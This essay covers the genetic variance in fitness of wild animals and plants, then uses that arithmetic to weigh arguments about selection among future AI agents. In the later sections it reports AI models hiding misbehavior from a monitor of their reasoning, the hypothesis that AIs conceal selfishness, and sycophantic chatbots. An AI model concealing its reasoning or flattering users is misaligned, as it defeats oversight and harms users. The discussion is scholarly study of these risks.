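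Earlier estimates had a median of 0.0225 and an average of 0.092. *The “fuel of evolution” is more abundant than previously thought*, a press release from Leibniz-IZW, the Berlin institute that studies the hyenas, attributes part of the difference to earlier researchers' incomplete treatment of animals without offspring. That is plausible, but the earlier figures came from 16 populations of 13 species, including plants, so some of the difference could be due to the choice of species.

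### Low heritability and a lot of luck

The heritability of fitness in the same populations averaged only 3 percent and was below 1 percent in 11 of them. This seems to contradict the large genetic variance, but heritability is a ratio:

heritability of fitness = V_A(w) ÷ total variance in relative fitness.

Dividing 0.185 by 0.03 gives a total variance of about 6. This figure is rough because both numbers are averages over different populations. The variance in relative survival was about as large in the 1977 finch drought, when 85 percent of the birds died. Over whole lifetimes, a variance this large is normal in animals that produce many young and lose most of them.

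Genes can matter even when luck causes most of the variation in fitness. Suppose one newborn in seven survives to breed, and every survivor has the same number of offspring. The variance in relative fitness is then 6. A V_A(w) of 0.185 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.43, so newborns one genetic standard deviation above average have an expected relative fitness of 1.43, and those one below have 0.57. The first group is more than twice as likely to survive to breed, at about 20 percent compared with 8 percent. But about 80 percent of the first group still die without breeding, so someone who watched only a few animals would attribute nearly all the differences in survival to luck.

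The low heritabilities of fitness on Rum and elsewhere are therefore poor evidence that genetic differences in fitness are small. Bad luck increases the total variance in fitness, which lowers the heritability without changing V_A(w), and V_A(w) sets the rate of adaptation.

Competition also reduces an individual's fitness much more for having poor genes overall than for having an unusual value of one trait. At the 2001 survey's median gradient, an individual one SD below average in a trait loses 0.16 in relative fitness. An individual one genetic SD below average in fitness loses 0.43 if V_A(w) is 0.185, or 0.32 if it is 0.100. In a sexual species, a parent that mates with an average partner passes on only half of this disadvantage, so it doesn't stay in a family line for long. Selection gradually removes the harmful genes from the whole population.

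### The most that any one trait can change

V_A(w) also limits how fast a single trait can respond to selection. The response is the genetic covariance between the trait and fitness, which can't exceed the product of their genetic SDs. When the trait is in SD units, its genetic SD is the square root of its heritability, so

response ≤ √(h² × V_A(w)).

Bonnet and his colleagues used a heritability of 0.3, which is about average for traits in wild populations. With a V_A(w) of 0.185, the most that selection could change a trait is √(0.3 × 0.185), or 0.24 SD per generation. This maximum ranged from 0.05 to 0.39 SD across the 19 populations.

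Observed changes are usually much smaller. In the collection of rates that Bonnet and colleagues cite, only about 10 percent exceeded 0.03 SD per generation and about 5 percent exceeded 0.13. The finches on Daphne are an exception. Their body size, which has a heritability of 0.75, increased by 0.36 SD in the generation after the 1977 drought. If selection caused the whole increase, the change in size alone would require a genetic variance in relative fitness of at least 0.36² ÷ 0.75, or 0.17, during that episode.

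A trait's response to selection reaches the ceiling only if the genes that affect the trait account for all the genetic variation in fitness. More realistically, many traits share the response. The table shows the largest possible response per generation for each trait when several genetically uncorrelated traits, each with a heritability of 0.3, share the response equally.

| Traits sharing the response | Ceiling for each if V_A(w) is 0.185 | Ceiling for each if V_A(w) is 0.100 |
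|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 SD | 0.17 SD |
| 10 | 0.07 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 50 | 0.03 SD | 0.02 SD |

With 50 traits, the maximum rate falls to about the level that most observed rates are below. A few years of poor food could hide a change that small, as with the deer's antlers.

The same arithmetic shows how weak selection on single traits can add up to substantial selection overall. A trait contributes about β²h² to V_A(w) if its gradient β reflects a real effect of the trait. At a heritability of 0.3, about 170 independent traits with gradients of 0.06 would produce a V_A(w) of 0.185, as would about 24 traits with gradients of 0.16. If the gradients are as uneven as in the 2001 survey, about 40 traits with a median gradient of 0.06 would be enough. An animal could easily have that many traits under selection, so the estimates of V_A(w) fit the weak selection that field studies usually find.

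Bonnet and his colleagues give further reasons why trait averages might not change while V_A(w) is large. Animals' direct responses to their conditions can hide genetic change. Evolution in the animals around them can also hide it, if an individual's size or success depends partly on its neighbors' genes. *There is more evolution than we previously thought in wild populations*, a co-author's blog post, adds that the adaptation might involve physiological traits nobody measured, or changes that go back and forth without accumulating.

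### Why average fitness doesn't keep rising

A V_A(w) of 0.10 means that selection raises average fitness by 10 percent in a generation. If nothing opposed it, a population whose average fitness had fallen by a third would recover in four or five generations. Bonnet and his colleagues calculated that 11 of the 19 populations would recover from such a loss in fewer than ten generations. If gains of this size continued for longer, a population would grow exponentially, but none of the 19 grew as this calculation predicts.

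The researchers infer that other processes were lowering fitness at the same time. New mutations are more often harmful than helpful, immigrants can bring in genes suited to conditions elsewhere, and the environment can get worse through a changing climate or more effective parasites. In a stable population with a V_A(w) of 0.10, these processes must cancel a 10 percent gain in fitness every generation. Bonnet and his colleagues think many of the populations would have grown more slowly or declined without adaptation.

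Soft selection, where success depends on how an animal compares with its neighbors, can have the same effect. V_A(w) can then remain large for generations while the average number of offspring doesn't rise. An individual with the older genes faces a worsening environment because its rivals keep improving.

The estimates of V_A(w) may simply be too high, which would also explain why the predicted growth didn't happen. Later work on baboons gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

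### Baboons, terns and inherited advantages

The yellow baboons of Amboseli in Kenya were one of the 19 populations, with a V_A(w) of 0.231. In a 2025 preprint, *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated*, Tuliozi, Archie and colleagues reanalyzed the population and obtained 0.90. They used only females, 265 of them with complete records, and counted only offspring that lived for at least a year. These choices make the two figures hard to compare directly, but the gap shows how much an estimate can depend on which animals researchers include and which offspring they count.

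All the detectable genetic variance in the females' lifetime success came from whether they survived to raise a first infant. Nearly half of the females in this population die before reproductive age. Among those that reproduced, genes had no measurable effect on how many infants they raised.

A V_A(w) of 0.90 implies that the baboons' average lifetime success should increase several-fold within two generations, but the population has grown only modestly since the 1970s. Tuliozi and colleagues found that breeding values for annual survival rose over the study, enough to predict that a female born in 2022 would have a 15 percent higher chance of surviving a year than one born in 1971. Actual survival did not clearly improve. A worsening environment could have hidden the genetic gain, as some of the plants the baboons rely on have declined sharply.

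But some of the apparent genetic variance may not be genetic. An infant baboon whose mother dies in its first year usually dies too, and daughters inherit their mother's social rank. A high-ranking family could therefore do well for generations without better genes, and its success would look heritable in a pedigree analysis. The model included a separate effect for each mother, which should remove some of this bias, but rank passes down female lines and can also make more distant relatives alike.

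Bonnet and his colleagues had tested for this problem in the hyenas, where rank is also socially inherited. According to Leibniz-IZW, two of them simulated a hyena population in which animals inherited success only socially, and compared its apparent V_A(w) with that of the real population. Their conclusion didn't change. This makes it unlikely that socially inherited rank explains the whole hyena result, but it could still inflate the estimate somewhat, and the problem could be larger in other social species.

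Not every population shows much genetic variance in fitness. In common terns, *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* estimated almost no variance in the part of the model for excess zeros. For the other part, the number of offspring, the estimate was 2.29 on the scale of offspring counts, but its interval ran from 0.002 to 12.3. The study concluded that the terns have very little capacity to adapt, but acknowledged that their true capacity remains partly unknown. The interval is so wide that this uncertainty deserves more weight than the conclusion.

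### Partridge peas and a direct test

Plants allow a stronger test because researchers can make the crosses themselves and plant each family at random across a field, so relatives don't share a territory or a mother's rank. Kulbaba, Sheth and colleagues (2019), in *Additive genetic variance for lifetime fitness and the capacity for adaptation*, did this with partridge pea, an annual prairie plant. Three years in a row, they planted seeds of known parentage from three populations in Minnesota and Iowa near their original sites, and counted how many seeds each planted seed produced.

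Fitness had additive genetic variance in all nine combinations of population and year. Dividing each variance by the square of average fitness puts it on the same scale as the animal estimates. The results range from about 0.4 to 5.8, and their median of about 1.2 is several times the average for birds and mammals. In two cases the population was shrinking, with averages of 0.64 and 0.73 seeds per seed planted, and Fisher's theorem predicted a rise to more than 1.9 in the next generation.

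That prediction holds only if the same families do well again, but the correlations between a family's success in different years were low, and two were slightly negative. So selection can be strong every year without favoring the same genes for long, which is one way genetic variance in fitness can persist.

Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, measured the genetic change in fitness after one generation of selection. In two of the years, they planted offspring of the previous year's plants among fresh seeds from the original crosses. Both generations grew in the same field under the same weather, so the researchers could separate genetic change from differences between years. They found a genetic gain in fitness in all six comparisons, though differences in environment between years generally had larger effects. When conditions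 got worse, the genetic gain often made up for a substantial part of the loss in fitness.

Shaw and colleagues calculate the gain as the variance among families divided by average fitness, which can't be negative, so finding gains in all six cases is weaker evidence than it seems. The size of the gains relative to the environmental effects is more informative, and it supports Bonnet and his colleagues' explanation of why the animal populations didn't grow.

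In another experiment, researchers planted seeds from one partridge pea population at three sites along a gradient of decreasing rainfall. According to *Comparing the Predicted versus Realized Rate of Adaptation of Chamaecrista fasciculata*, Fisher's theorem predicted adaptation at all three. The response was smaller than predicted at two sites and in the opposite direction at the third, because the conditions that determined which plants did best changed between generations. V_A(w) is a better measure of how strong selection is now than of how fit the next generation will be.

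### How fast a population can keep changing

In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Mark Pagel and his colleagues concluded that most species can sustain a change of only about 0.02 to 0.04 SD per generation. The ceiling of 0.24 SD per generation seems hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

The researchers simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, each with one heritable trait and a bell-shaped fitness peak. The optimum stayed fixed for 10,000 generations, then moved by a constant amount every generation. They chose the ranges for the peak's width and the optimum's speed so that selection would resemble the 2,720 field estimates. The match is rough. They rescaled those estimates to a maximum of 1 on the grounds that selection on fitness itself has a slope of 1, which is true of mean-standardized gradients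 but not of gradients per SD like these.

Half of the populations went extinct within 141 generations after the optimum began to move. Only 5 percent kept up with it for the full 240,000 generations, and their traits changed by a median of 0.031 SD per generation. These survivors had about twice the usual supply of new mutations. Adjusting for this reduced the median to 0.019 SD, close to their theoretical maximum sustainable rate of 0.022 SD.

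Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the simulation restored each population to 1,000 individuals after every round of deaths, however few had survived. When Pagel and colleagues instead counted a population as lost once half its members died in one generation, the median survival time fell to 47 generations. On the other hand, the simulated animals couldn't adjust to new conditions within their own lifetimes, as many birds do with their laying dates.

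The two results are compatible. The 0.24 SD is the most that one trait could change in one generation if it accounted for all the heritable variation in fitness, whereas 0.02 to 0.04 SD per generation is the rate a trait can sustain for thousands of generations without the population dying out. Artificial selection shows that the higher rate is biologically possible for a while. Fruit flies in one laboratory experiment gained bristles at about 0.2 SD per generation for 75 to 90 generations. But such experiments typically discard 80 to 95 percent of the animals in each generation and then restore the population's size, which doesn't happen in the wild.

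It is still unclear where so much genetic variance in fitness comes from. A trait with a heritability of 0.3 that changes by 0.03 SD per generation contributes about 0.003 to V_A(w), so it would take about 60 such traits to reach 0.185. Each trait would lag behind its own moving optimum. On a peak with a squared width (ω²) of 20, the lag would be about 2 SDs and would lower average fitness by 10 percent. If the losses from 60 traits multiplied, average fitness would fall to about 0.2 percent of its maximum. Even on much narrower peaks, with an ω² of 4, it would fall to about 22 percent of its maximum.

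Few populations could survive the larger of those losses, so V_A(w) probably doesn't come mainly from dozens of traits steadily tracking moving optima. Harmful mutations that selection keeps removing could supply part of it, and so could genes that help in some years and hurt in others. Neither requires a lasting change in a trait's average. It isn't possible to tell from the 2022 estimates how much each contributes.

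## What field measurements can say about competition among future agents

In wild birds and mammals, inherited differences in total fitness can be large even though most measured traits seem to have little effect on it. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked a related question about how closely competition would determine the values of future agents, meaning the things they pursue for their own sake. These agents might be AI systems or digital copies of human minds that compete for energy, computing power and money, with the successful ones making successors that resemble them. An agent that puts resources into music or helping strangers has less left for making successors. Such agents could persist under loose competition, but tight competition would leave only agents devoted to their own spread.

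### Why competition might decide what agents value

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines people copying their minds into computers. These "uploads" then buy specialized modules to do more and more of their mental work, from arithmetic to personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do everything themselves are less efficient and are outcompeted. The result could be a rich and technically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the agents stay conscious, but those that do ceaseless dull work outcompete those that spend time on humor, love or games, so these interests die out. Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic."

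Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he rejects two reasons for confidence that neither will happen. The first is that people today have far fewer children than they could support, which seems to show that they can pursue other goals despite competition. He thinks this is temporary, because human desires evolved under different conditions and haven't adapted to contraception. The second is that art and play might survive for the same reason as extravagant animal displays, such as the peacock's tail, which spread because only a healthy animal can sustain them. But digital minds need not reproduce sexually, an auditor could check their qualities with fewer resources than a display would take, and the displays that survived might have no value in themselves.

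*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to AI systems. Natural selection requires variation, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI development meets all three conditions, because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects the process to favor selfish AIs, by which he means AIs whose behavior spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. For example, an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that is never allowed to break the law.

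Finches and red deer meet the same three conditions for natural selection, yet selection on their measured traits ranges from severe to undetectable. Meeting the conditions therefore shows that selection will occur, but not how strong it will be. Hendrycks accepts that how intense it will be remains an open question. He expects high intensity if AIs adapt rapidly, if many different AIs exist, or if economic or international competition is fierce. He says anyone who considers natural selection negligible would have to argue against all of these.

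His list mixes the strength of selection with the speed of adaptation. A population can adapt rapidly because selection is strong in each generation or because many generations of weak selection pass quickly. Field gradients measure only the strength of selection, so they aren't evidence for or against the part of his argument that depends on the number of generations.

### Why selection might favor obedience or patience instead

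In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Humans likewise control which AI systems get developed and released, so whether AIs become selfish depends on which traits humans select. Market competition doesn't necessarily undermine this control. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insist on safety. However, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

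Boudry restated the argument in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), granting that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish creatures and works in computers as well as in living cells. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise finds nothing in current AI development that would create a desire to dominate. It predicts that AIs will become submissive and sycophantic, and identifies chatbots that confirm users' delusions as the main danger.

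The prediction of sycophancy also weakens the comparison with dogs. Flattery spreads because users like it, even when it harms them. *Studies On Slack*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an experiment in which researchers eliminated insect groups that grew too large, hoping the survivors would evolve to have fewer young. Instead, the insects began eating one another's young, which was one of several ways the groups stayed small. The case shows that breeders can get the result they select for by a means they didn't want.

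Hendrycks adds that competition constrains the breeders too, because a company that refuses to build the most competitive AI may lose to one that builds it. He also thinks an AI that understands the selection criteria could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their reply counts against the claim that selection first produces selfishness, but selection could still spread a selfish tendency that training had produced by accident. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) cites evidence of concealment from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues. When the researchers penalized AI models for misbehavior visible in the models' written reasoning, strong training pressure led the models to conceal it instead of stopping.

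Free competition between reproducing AIs hardly exists now. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most obvious selection pressure on today's most powerful systems comes from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model to score better on an objective. Selection by developers and users, who replace one system with another as they see how each performs, could matter more in the future.

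Alexander's subject is slack, or freedom from intense competition. He imagines a planet where an eye needs three parts, each of which is useless without the others and requires 1 percent more food. If the fittest animal always wins, the first part never survives long enough for the others to appear. Weaker competition and more luck give the eye a chance to evolve. Similarly, a monopoly can pay for research that takes decades to turn a profit. This is a good argument that maximum competition doesn't produce the most successful agents. But this kind of slack protects traits that are a burden at first and an advantage later, so it offers less hope for values that never help an agent compete.

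None of these works bases its argument on selection measured in the wild. Applying such measurements to future agents is an extrapolation that neither side has made and no experiment has tested.

### Small disadvantages over many generations

The hopeful version of that extrapolation is that future agents could hold many values that do not maximize their success. The argument is that selection on a typical trait is weak and varies from year to year, and that wild populations remain full of variation despite constant competition.

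Another of Alexander's examples exposes the main weakness. On an imaginary planet, a solar flare once an eon kills every animal without a magnetic shield, and shielded animals have 1 percent higher metabolic costs. Between flares the unshielded animals take over, and almost the whole population dies in the next one. If the extra cost means 1 percent fewer offspring, the odds of finding a shielded animal rather than an unshielded one after t generations are

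odds = starting odds × 0.99^t.

If the numbers start equal, the odds are still 0.90 to 1 after ten generations, but they fall to 0.37 to 1 after 100 and to about 1 to 23,000 after 1,000.

The table shows how long a type takes to fall from half of the population to one in a thousand. It uses generation times of roughly eight years, as in red deer, and one day, which is within the range Bostrom suggests for uploads. The last column gives the number of individuals a biologist would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the disadvantage in one generation, if the two types were equally common and relative fitness had a standard deviation of 1.

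| Disadvantage per generation | Generations needed | At 8 years each | At 1 day each | Individuals needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 40 | 320 years | 40 days | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 690 | 5,500 years | 1.9 years | about 310,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,900 | 55,000 years | 19 years | about 31 million |
| 0.01% | 69,000 | 550,000 years | 190 years | about 3 billion |

A 1 percent disadvantage would be hard to detect even with the quarter of a million lifetimes in the largest study of wild birds and mammals. If "weak" means that biologists found no significant selection, the hopeful inference fails, because their studies can't detect differences that would decide the outcome over a thousand generations.

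A selection gradient can be weak even when the fitness peak is steep, so an agent whose values differ greatly from other agents' might do much worse than the gradient suggests. An agent's values would influence many of its decisions, so selection on a single measured trait may be a poor comparison. Inherited differences in total fitness are a better comparison, and they are much larger.

The calculation concerns shares, and a type's share can fall while its numbers grow. Bostrom separates falling shares from falling numbers as two senses of being outcompeted. Suppose the favored type grows by 2 percent per generation and the other leaves 1 percent fewer successors. After 1,000 generations, the disfavored type is about 17,000 times as numerous as at the start, although its rivals outnumber it 23,000 to one. This growth requires unclaimed resources. Once they run out, one type can grow only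 if the other shrinks. Relative fitness can't show which situation a population is in, because dividing by the average removes overall growth. Bostrom considers the falling share a disaster in either case, because the other agents would use up resources that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

### How much fluctuation helps

Selection that changes direction gives a disfavored type some good generations. To see how much this helps, suppose the logarithm of its odds falls by an average of 0.01 per generation, which is almost the same as a 1 percent disadvantage, but varies around that average with an SD of 0.1. If generations are independent, the trend grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated noise grows only with its square root:

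trend = 0.01 × t, noise = 0.1 × √t.

| Generations | Accumulated trend | Typical accumulated noise | Chance that the disfavored type has gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 38% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 400 | 4 | 2 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.1% |

For the first few dozen generations, an observer could easily mistake the losing type for the winner. If the standard deviation (SD) of the advantage per generation is ten times its average, the accumulated average advantage equals the typical accumulated fluctuation after 100 generations and is larger from then on. In general, the two become equal after (SD ÷ average)² generations.

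In the wild, the crossover could come much sooner. Caruso and colleagues' field estimates have an average gradient of 0.06 and a real SD of 0.083. If each estimate covers one generation and the generations are independent, a lineage one trait SD from the average in the disfavored direction would reach the crossover after about two generations. Fluctuation of this size would therefore protect such a lineage only briefly, but it would protect one with an average disadvantage of 0.01 for about 70 generations.

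Successive years often resemble each other, which makes runs of good and bad years longer. A correlation of 0.5 between one generation and the next would triple the crossover time in the table's example to about 300 generations, and a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to about 900. But longer bad runs increase the risk that the type disappears before conditions improve.

Fluctuating fitness can also be a disadvantage in itself, as it may have been for unusual lizards in Florida. If a lineage's fitness varies with an SD of 0.1 around the same average as a steady rival's, its mean log fitness per generation is lower by about 0.005, half the variance. After 1,000 generations, the ratio of its numbers to the rival's has typically fallen to less than 1 percent of its starting value.

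Types disappear even without a trend on either scale. With an SD of 0.1 per generation, the odds typically reach about 24 to 1 in favor of one type after 1,000 generations, and about 22,000 to 1 after 10,000. A population of 1,000 can't keep both types for long at such odds. Luck in who reproduces also eliminates types, even without selection. In a population of 1,000 agents where each generation replaces the last, two equally successful types that start in equal numbers coexist for about 1,400 generations on average. A type that starts at 1 percent of the population has a 99 percent chance of being the one that disappears.

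Luck can also hold back the more competitive type. In a population of 20 with two equally common types, the one with a 1 percent advantage takes over only about 55 percent of the time, but in a population of 1,000 it almost always does. A single new agent with that advantage has only about a 2 percent chance of founding a lasting line if the number of successors varies at random. This gives other agents time, but only if such competitors appear rarely.

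### Offsetting the disadvantage

Diversity lasts only if something removes the average disadvantage of the less successful types, or reverses it when they become rare. Competition can do this. If agents with unusual values use resources that others neglect, as finches with unusual beaks may do, even strong competition could preserve several sets of values indefinitely. But the evidence that rare types gain such advantages in nature is thin, and nobody knows whether future agents with different values would need different resources.

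Bostrom proposes changing the conditions deliberately, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds. Protecting other values this way would cost less if selection against them is weak, though even a small disadvantage isn't safe to ignore. If eudaemonic agents leave 1 percent fewer successors, a subsidy that raises their number by about 1 percent stops the decline. A 16 percent disadvantage would require a transfer nearly twenty times as large.

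He argues that only a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making power, could maintain such a policy. A single country that subsidized less productive activities would lose ground to rivals that didn't, so selection would reappear between countries. By the same arithmetic, if a policy slowed a country's growth by 0.1 percent per generation of agents relative to one initially equal rival, the country's share would take 6,900 generations to fall from half to one in a thousand. Slow generations would leave plenty of time to reach an agreement, but if a generation lasted a day, the decline would take 19 years.

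Alexander offers a less centralized solution, in which a group imposes rules on its members and wins because of them. For example, cells in a body mostly don't multiply at the body's expense, and universities give researchers tenure so that they can attempt long projects. Such rules spread when they help one group compete with another, so they would protect kindness or art only where kindness or art makes the group more successful. Bostrom mentions one exception, in which advanced agents can commit themselves permanently to an alliance. Eudaemonic agents might then bargain for a place in the winning coalition and keep it after the contest ends.

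Free riding threatens any arrangement that depends on voluntary effort. Bostrom notes that a million people might all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, yet each leave the work to the others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* applies similar reasoning to alignment, meaning AI behavior that serves human interests. If everyone shares the benefits of the human behavior that sustains alignment, selection favors people who leave that behavior to others. Selection might also preserve some helpful AI behavior, but too little to prevent human decline. If an AI population can't restore itself without humans, the harm it does is partly self-limiting, because AI reproduction weakens as human numbers fall. The paper warns that selection can also erode this dependence.

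### What may not carry over from animals

A sexually reproducing animal passes on only part of what made it different, while a digital agent could pass on everything. Selection that shifts a trait with a heritability of 0.3 would shift a perfectly copied trait more than three times as far per generation. The difference is greater for a whole lineage. Suppose a founder's relative fitness is 0.57, which is one genetic standard deviation below average in the wild birds and mammals. If mating with average partners halves the disadvantage each generation, the founder's line keeps about 36 percent of its original share after ten generations. A line of exact copies keeps about 0.4 percent. High copying fidelity therefore intensifies competition between types that already exist.

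Accurate copying could weaken competition by preventing new types from appearing. The DNA copying machinery makes about one error per 100,000 units before proofreading and repair, according to Boudry and Friederich, and error-correcting codes could make digital copying far more reliable than that. But Bostrom expects new variants to arise anyway, as agents learn, acquire abilities and combine modules in unforeseen ways. He adds that some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make many copies of themselves, so the initial population would already contain strong competitors. Stored copies would weaken competition, since someone could restart a digital lineage after it had died out.

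**Generation time.** Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. Shorter generations make competition more intense per year, even if selection is no stronger in each generation. They also make it less likely that conditions will change in time to save a losing type. Suppose a generation lasts a day and market conditions change once a year. A type that leaves 10 percent fewer successors per generation in a bad year goes through 365 generations before conditions change, and even a population of billions would probably have none left by then. For a finch that lives for several years, the same bad year is a small part of one generation.

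**Deliberate redesign.** Field estimates describe selection among existing individuals. When parents or engineers change what they pass on, the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, has a second term:

change in the average = cov(w, z) + average(w × Δz).

The average value of a trait among agents can change through selection and through differences between agents and their successors. Suppose agents use an average of 10 percent of their resources for things other than competing, and selection lowers that average by half a percentage point per generation. If designers add half a point to each successor, the average stays at 10 percent. If they instead remove two points from each successor to gain an advantage, the average falls by 2.5 points per generation and reaches zero after four generations.

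Redesign can therefore strengthen or weaken the effect of competition on agents' values, and it can easily outweigh the selection that field studies measure. Boudry and Friederich point out that developers also borrow improvements from one another and make large changes at once, so lines of descent become tangled. An agent that can adopt a rival's methods without adopting its values need not lose to it, so competition constrains its values less. But Bostrom thinks agents that foresee defeat may give up eudaemonic activities before any rival overtakes them. Values would then change to suit the competition even if no agent were eliminated.

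Two agents with different values can compete in the same way. One may want resources for their own sake, while the other plans to spend them on art once its position is secure. Until then, both could leave the same number of successors, so selection would favor neither set of values. This loosens the constraint on agents' values without loosening the one on their behavior. Bostrom fears that some eudaemonic agents would survive only by suppressing their inclinations forever.

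A correlation between values and success could also mislead an observer, as it may have done with red deer antlers. Agents with more resources can be more generous and also make more successors. Generosity would then seem to help even if each generous act slightly reduced the number of successors. Conversely, if agents in secure positions have no reason to cooperate, cooperation could seem to hurt even if it helps. A useful measurement would compare agents that have different values but the same resources.

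Values act through behavior, and field studies have rarely measured selection on behavior. We can't tell from this gap whether selection on values would be weaker or stronger than selection on beaks. The field record therefore contains almost no direct evidence for the hopeful inference, even setting aside the differences between animals and machines.

Experiments on artificial agents could supply some of the evidence that field measurements lack. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes populations of 20 language-model agents that sell answers to arithmetic problems. Agents inherit their prompts, the standing instructions that guide their behavior, and new agents replace those that go bankrupt. One market rewards accuracy and another rewards using little text. The agents developed undesirable traits that neither market directly rewarded. They could not plan against one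 another, so strategic deception of rivals doesn't explain the result.

The experiment also includes a neutral condition, in which agents vary and pass on their traits but all spread at the same rate. This helps to separate the two terms of the Price equation, because any consistent change in the neutral population must come from changes to prompts during copying. Few field studies of animals have such a control. In a population of 20, however, chance would outweigh a 1 percent disadvantage. An experiment of this size can therefore reveal strong selection and unexpected side effects, but not the small differences that accumulate over a thousand generations.
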